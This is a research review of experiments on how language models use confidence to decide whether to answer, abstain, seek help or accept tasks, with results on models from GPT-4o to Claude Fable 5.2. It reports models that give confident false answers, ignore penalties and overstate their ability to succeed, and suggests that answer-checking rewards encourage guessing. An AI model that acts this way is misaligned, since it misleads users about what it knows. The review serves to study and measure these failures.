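As part of a larger experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) changed a model's confidence directly to see whether this changed how often it abstained. They divide the decision into two stages, in which the model first forms a degree of confidence in an answer, then compares it with a threshold and abstains if it is too low.

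GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and got 63.7% right. When the same questions included a fifth option, to abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. If it had declined exactly the questions it got wrong the first time, it would have declined 36.3% and made no errors, so its abstention was not very selective.

Its decisions nevertheless followed its confidence. The probability it had given its answer in the first round, rescaled for calibration, predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as any of the alternatives: the meaning of the question, the availability of relevant outside text, and how often GPT-4o answered correctly with the options in a different order. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

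For the causal test, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal states they could change. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where the preference was weak. They calculated the difference between the average internal states in the two groups, then added or subtracted it while the model worked on new questions. Without intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. With the strongest push towards high confidence, it abstained on 7.0% and got 53.7% of its answers right. With the strongest push towards low confidence, it abstained on 66.5% and got 59.2% of its answers right. This implies that it got about half of the extra questions it answered under the high-confidence push right, so the intervention changed how often it abstained much more than its ability to pick out errors.

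Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule for acting on it. These shares are hard to interpret because their measure of the change in confidence includes the change in the probability of the "abstain" option, which the model chose whenever it was the most probable. They also built the pattern from the model's preference for answering over abstaining, so it may reflect a general inclination to abstain as well as confidence.

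Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, reports a test that avoids much of this problem. It used patterns taken from Gemma 4 31B's internal states just after the model answered, before any prompt mentioned abstaining. One pattern was the difference between the states for answers the model had rated highly and those for answers it had rated poorly, after removing any overlap with confidence based on token probabilities. Shifting the model's internal states along this pattern towards low confidence still made it abstain more. Shifting them the other way had less effect, but the model abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with.

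The second stage is easier to influence, because researchers can simply tell a model which threshold to use. Kumaran and colleagues did so with thresholds from 0% to 100%, and GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would be undecided when its confidence equalled the threshold. GPT-4o was undecided when, in percentage points,

threshold ≈ 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

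At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%, so GPT-4o would usually abstain even when told to answer above 50%. Gemma hardly responded to the same instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one. Models can apply a given threshold, but how they apply it depends heavily on the model and the wording.

Confidence also predicts whether a model will keep its answer when challenged. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it the answer and accuracy of a fictitious second model. Gemma readily gave in to contrary advice when its initial confidence was below a certain threshold, but abruptly stopped doing so above it. The researchers had measured this confidence from Gemma's token probabilities,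 which never appeared in the conversation, so the model could not have read its confidence there.

Seeing its own first answer also made the model less likely to change it, even though this gave the model no new evidence about the city. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had hidden it.

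### Confidence in words when errors are costly

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models answer questions or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. As in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, each penalty implies a confidence threshold for answering, which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. A model that reports 70% confidence should therefore abstain at both penalties.

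The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. The table gives results for five of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided each score by one plus the penalty to make scores comparable across penalties. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score from following its stated confidence |
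|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 42.0% | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.9% | 16.0% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 nano | 67.5% | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 16.3% | −0.288 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 82.6% | 16.0% | −0.107 | 0.002 |

GPT-5 mini, for example, reported reasonable confidence percentages, with a calibration error of only 0.09, but it kept answering when those percentages were too low to justify answering. Acting on them would mainly have prevented losses, since the scores in the last column are close to what a model would get by never answering.

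On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, the models' stated confidence was badly wrong. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, with a calibration error of 0.50. All ten models would have lost less if they had acted on their stated confidence, but they would have done better still by abstaining on every question.

Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. The first version explained the scoring and then asked for the model's best answer, which may have contributed to the result. The second told the models to use their confidence and to abstain if they were not confident enough. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the penalty rose, although still too little.

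### Why stated confidence can both predict and fail to guide abstention

Kumaran's main experiment seems to contradict these results. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUC. For models that answered without written reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. What remained still predicted abstention, with a median AUC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

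Kumaran tested which questions a model declines, while Wang and colleagues tested whether it declines more of them when the penalty for errors rises. A model with a fixed confidence threshold would abstain on its least confident answers but would not abstain more as the penalty rose. If the threshold were very low, the model would almost never abstain. In terms of the two stages, confidence affects the decision, but the threshold does not move with the penalty as it should.

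You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, provide more direct evidence for this. Seven open models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert of stated accuracy for a fee. A right answer from either source earned one point, so a model should ask for help only when

its own confidence < the expert's accuracy − the cost of asking

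All seven models asked for help more often when their confidence was lower. But when asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed how often they asked by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points. Under the formula, it should have risen by 42 to 72 percentage points. In the most extreme condition, the penalty for asking was at least 1.5 points, so a model scored lower if it asked and the expert was right than if it answered wrongly itself. The models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions.

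Difficulty with the calculation explains part of this. In a separate test without factual questions, the models chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time when they saw the accuracies and the cost, but 83.4% to 99.7% of the time when they saw the two expected scores. Supplying such scores alongside real questions helped less because it made the models' own answers worse.

A study by You and colleagues also tested a simple rule, applied outside the model, that compared expected scores to choose between the model's answer and the expert's. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. It did just as well using each model's average accuracy as using the model's stated confidence on each question, so most of the gain came from a better rule and almost none from knowledge of which questions the model could answer.

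### When obeying a self-assessment makes an agent worse

If the confidence that guides a model's decisions can differ from the confidence it reports, developers have to decide which to trust when the two disagree. One natural rule, which Agolli calls the *veto*, is that an agent should give up any conclusion its self-assessment rejects. Agolli argues that following this rule can make an agent worse at telling sound reasoning from unsound reasoning. An agent that keeps a conclusion while judging it unjustified is *epistemically akratic*, a term adapted from the Greek word for weakness of will.

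The best defence of the veto is practical. Suppose a reliable reviewer warns an agent about 1,000 of its conclusions, and 900 of them are ill-founded. The agent gains a point for each well-founded conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each ill-founded one it keeps. Giving them all up scores 0 and keeping them all scores 100 − 900 = −800, so an agent that cannot tell the two kinds apart should give them all up.

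Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95% of the well-founded conclusions and 5% of the ill-founded ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 well-founded and 45 ill-founded conclusions and scores +50.

In the extended example, the agent cannot use this signal when it assesses itself, but it has some other evidence, such as the result of a fallible check. The 1,000 conclusions divide as follows.

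| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Well-founded conclusions | Ill-founded conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is correct for 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But a veto changes the outcome only in the second row, which covers the 101 conclusions that the agent would otherwise keep and the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong about 57 of these, so dropping all 101 lowers the score from 50 to 37. High overall accuracy therefore does not justify a veto, because the self-assessment may be much less accurate in the cases where the veto applies.

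The agent's self-assessment can show which conclusions need checking even where it should not decide which ones to keep, so Agolli does not conclude that the agent should ignore it. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that its self-assessment rejects are ill-founded, compared with one of the 39 that it approves. If the agent can check a conclusion for 0.2 points before reporting it, checking all 101 rejected conclusions uses 20.2 points and leaves 57 sound reports, for a net gain of 36.8 points. Reporting them all unchecked would gain only 13.

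The arithmetic is correct, but the benefit depends on an unusually good signal. When ill-founded conclusions outnumber well-founded ones nine to one, following a signal beats giving up every conclusion only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to accompany a well-founded conclusion as an ill-founded one. Agolli's signal is 19 times as likely. A signal present for 80% of the well-founded conclusions and 20% of the ill-founded ones would keep 80 well-founded and 180 ill-founded conclusions, for a score of −100, so the veto would be better. Agolli's signal has an AUC of 0.95, well above the 0.5 to 0.75 that Ackerman found for token probabilities, although a graded signal with a strict cut-off might still exceed the nine-to-one ratio.

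No study has yet shown a model in the condition Agolli describes. The experiments on confidence measure whether answers are correct, but a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. They also do not test whether a model's signal stays useful after a credible warning while remaining inaccessible to the model's self-assessment.

Kumaran found that a probe on Gemma 4's state just after it answered predicted its later decision to abstain with an AUC of 0.94, much better than its stated confidence and token probabilities did together. A similar probe for whether the answer was right reached only 0.66, about the same as those measures combined. The state contained extra information about what the model would do, but apparently none about whether its answer was right, which is the information Agolli's argument requires.

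### Comparison with animals, and the role of post-training

The tests of models partly meet the criteria that researchers developed for animals. The models faced unfamiliar games and received no reward after each decision, so they could not have learned during the experiment which questions brought low rewards. But post-training may have rewarded caution on similar questions, and outsiders usually cannot check whether it did.

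Response competition is a more serious problem, because Kumaran and colleagues offered abstention as a fifth option beside the four answers, like the dolphin's third paddle. Ackerman reduced this problem in a version of the Delegate Game where models chose whether to answer or delegate before they could answer. The effect was smaller in this version but generally remained.

None of these experiments shows that the models relied on a cue hidden from observers. A weak private signal appears when models disagree, but researchers have not linked it to any decision to abstain or delegate. The causal evidence from models is still more direct than most of the causal evidence from animals, because researchers can change a particular internal state and watch the decision change. Carruthers's explanation that the monkeys foresee a bad outcome and avoid it fits these models poorly, because the models'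 choices respond so little to the penalty for errors. The results support a limited form of procedural metacognition, which does not require a model to represent its own ignorance.

All of these experiments used post-trained models, so it is unknown whether base models would show the same effects. The differences between developers' models suggest that post-training affects at least how willing a model is to abstain or delegate. You et al. show that further training can improve the second stage (deciding when to ask) separately. They trained three models to weigh their confidence against the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking. On new questions, the points lost through poor choices fell by 59–87%, while the models' accuracy when answering alone changed by no more than one percentage point. However, the models also became less consistent between offers of equal value.

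*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that when a model's confidence was trained directly, it tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on less similar questions it tracked only how consistently the model gave the same answer.

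## Whether models recognise ignorance outside what they were trained on

Most experiments on abstention used exam and trivia questions, which resemble the tests that developers train models on. A model could learn which of those questions to avoid and still invent answers to unfamiliar kinds of questions. Researchers have therefore collected questions that are beyond a model's knowledge for different reasons.

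| Kind of question | Who could answer it | Clue in the question itself |
|---|---|---|
| Invented person or place | nobody | an unfamiliar name |
| Event after the training data ends | anyone who follows the news | a recent date |
| Obscure fact | a few people and some models | an obscure subject |
| Missing premise | anyone who has the missing detail | a gap in the text |
| Question without a known answer | nobody | the type of question |

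Whether free will exists is an open question for every person and every model. A model can learn from its training text that people call such questions open, and then decline to answer them without any information about its own knowledge. Someone who had never used the model could pick out the same questions.

Questions about obscure facts test self-knowledge more directly than questions about invented names, recent events or missing premises, because one model may be able to answer a question that another can't, although models also lack many of the same facts. No model has the answer when a name is invented or an event is recent, but it still has to detect that the name or event is unfamiliar. Questions with a missing premise mainly test how carefully a model reads.

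### From open questions to missing premises

SelfAware (2023), an influential early test, paired each question that had no known answer with an answerable one. It scored twenty models using software that detected expressions of uncertainty. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, describe the unanswerable questions as subjective, speculative or without scientific consensus.

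*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, some concern facts that have changed since the model's training, and some leave out a necessary detail. For example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the prescribed dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in ordinary problems.

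Researchers measured how often each model abstained when it should have. The best results were nearly perfect on one set of questions without known answers, and the worst were close to zero on a set of medical questions. Models struggled with every kind of question except those without a known answer. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the best and worst results is very large.

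### Invented names, recent events and blacked-out documents

Şenol and colleagues built their own test, EHQ-3000, with 750 questions of each of four kinds: questions about invented people, places and works, questions about events after the models' training data ended, questions about obscure but true facts, and questions about a short document in which the researchers had blacked out only the value asked for. In August 2026 they ran the test on 14 models with reasoning switched off.

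The score gives 30% of its weight to how often a model declines or hedges, 45% to how often it avoids an unqualified false answer, and 25% to how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer. On invented names, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. These figures imply that the weakest model declined or hedged on at most 14% of the names, and the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4, on at least 91%. Models scored highest on blacked-out documents, averaging 0.68, and lowest on obscure facts, averaging 0.40. They gave correct, unqualified answers to 23.6% of the obscure questions, so the models knew the answers to many of them.

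Models that did well on invented names also tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. None of the three correlated clearly with performance on blacked-out documents. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented names and first on the documents, while Claude Sonnet 4 came first on the names and eleventh on the documents. Fourteen models are too few to prove that the two abilities are separate, but these results give developers no good reason to assume that a model with one has the other.

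The researchers also restored the missing value in 259 of the documents. Models declined or hedged on 96.6% of the blacked-out versions and answered 99.2% of the restored ones correctly, so they were responding to the gap rather than declining every question about a document. The other three kinds had no such check, so a model that was cautious about all names, real or invented, would look as if it recognised the invented ones.

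When people regraded 560 replies, they found that the automated grader had put the share in which models declined or hedged about 14 percentage points too low. The error was smaller for the four Claude models, which still took the top four places under human grading.

### Knowing more and recognising more ignorance

A model can give fewer false answers because it knows more, or because it declines more of the questions it cannot answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and found that size had almost no effect on abstention. On questions whose answers had changed since training, more accurate models tended to abstain less.

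Scores on some tests depend on how much a model knows as well as on how well it judges its own knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 453 very hard questions in science, mathematics and other subjects, then asked in a separate conversation whether the model knew how to solve each one. A model earned a point if its yes or no matched whether it had answered correctly. Scores on this task appear to range from 23.6 for Claude 3 Haiku to 65.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning. But a model that always says yes scores exactly its accuracy, so its score will rise as it learns more science, even if it gets no better at judging itself. A weak model that failed 80% of the questions could score 80, higher than any of the 18, by always saying no. The test also does not separate different kinds of ignorance.

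EHQ-3000 allows a better comparison, because the models cannot answer most of its questions. The table shows four older models, each followed by a newer one from the same family. Percentages are of all questions, except in the fifth column.

| Model | Declined or hedged | Correct | False | False, as a share of questions not answered correctly by declining or otherwise | Calibration error when answering |
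|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85.9% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 12% | 0.52 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 2.7% | 11.1% | 11% | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2% | 5.2% | 12.6% | 13% | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 18% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.5% | 7.6% | 55.9% | 61% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5% | 8.5% | 48.9% | 53% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% | 70% | 0.70 |
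| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.0% | 8.9% | 63.1% | 69% | 0.37 |

Each newer model scores higher overall than the older one, by 0.05 on average, but only the newer Llama declined or hedged noticeably more often. Nearly 90% of GPT-5.4 mini's gain came from more accurate confidence percentages. Claude Sonnet 5 gave more false answers than Claude Sonnet 4, but also twice as many correct ones, and its percentages were a much better guide to which answers to trust. Models differ far more between families than between generations, which suggests that developers' post-training choices matter more than a model's age.

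### The strongest models of late 2026

The independent tester Artificial Analysis publishes results for current models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed the test to penalise wrong guesses. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones, so declining costs nothing. A separate measure, the false-answer rate, is

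false answers / (false answers + partial answers + questions declined)

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored just above zero. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on an earlier leaderboard from the same firm, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate on a later one. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last two columns below follow from the published accuracy and net score.

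| Model | Correct | Net score | False, share of all questions | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. The last column is still roughly comparable, because removing questions a model answers correctly does not change its false-answer rate.

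Fable 5.2 gave about 12 false answers per hundred questions, half as many as Fable 5.1's 24, mostly because it knew more. If its false-answer rate had stayed at 73%, it would have given about 15, so the lower rate accounts for only three of the 12 fewer false answers. That lower rate suggests Fable 5.2 also recognised a somewhat larger share of what it didn't know.

Other models decline far more of what they don't know. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest false-answer rate, at 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, which are all 64 or higher, so it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model can therefore achieve a low rate without knowing much, by declining almost everything it is unsure of, including questions it would have got right.

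A high rate also doesn't prove that a model can't recognise its own ignorance. Under the net score, a model benefits on average from answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Fable 5.2 gave about 87 correct answers for every 13 false ones, so a calibrated model could have made as many errors. Its confidence on each question would be needed to find out whether it had any sign of which answers were false.

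### Predicting success at tasks

A model that works as an agent needs to judge whether it can complete a task, which often depends more on skill than on any single fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't, but this ability improved in more capable versions only among the Claude models.

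In a second experiment, models received nine contracts in turn, each for one programming task. They could accept or decline each contract, earning a dollar for success and losing a dollar for failure. On average, the model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing.

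Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious overall and so excluded more of the tasks it would have failed, but it did not get better at telling the two groups of tasks apart. The experiment also provides little evidence about knowledge specific to one model. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that all the original models had solved or all had failed, so someone who could recognise a hard programming task would have done well too.

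The models' decisions closely followed their stated confidence, unlike in the experiment where models kept answering despite heavy penalties. One possible reason is that here they were instructed to decline any contract they were not confident about. They still accepted too many contracts because their confidence was too high.

In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 multi-step software repairs and gave a new confidence estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs that eventually succeeded, but it also rose slowly on those that failed. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing than at the first step.

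Such judgements can also depend on how a task is worded. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident of solving. The researchers then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions and changed the numbers by about 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 46% of the altered problems to be beyond its abilities, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each judged 79% to be beyond theirs. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the original confidence came from memorised problems. The replacement terms may instead have made some problems harder or incoherent, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand.

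### What reasoning at length does to abstention

Training a model to reason step by step can make it less likely to abstain when a question lacks necessary information. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science, and often made up the missing information. Allowing one of them up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512 raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes made it worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

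The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. The problem may therefore be that models do not act on their doubt when they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model after successive stages of post-training and found that it abstained less after the stage in which a program checked its answers and correct ones were rewarded. They suspect that such rewards favour a definite answer, which fits the argument that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

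These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models show different results on factual questions. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 77%, 78% and 79% of questions correctly at its three highest effort settings, with net scores (correct minus wrong answers) of 64, 65 and 67. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it therefore gave false answers to between 57% and 59% and abstained on the others. More effort slightly increased its accuracy but did not noticeably change this false-answer rate. Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, had a false-answer rate of only 4%. A model can therefore reason extensively and still often abstain on factual questions, but these results do not cover questions with a missing premise.
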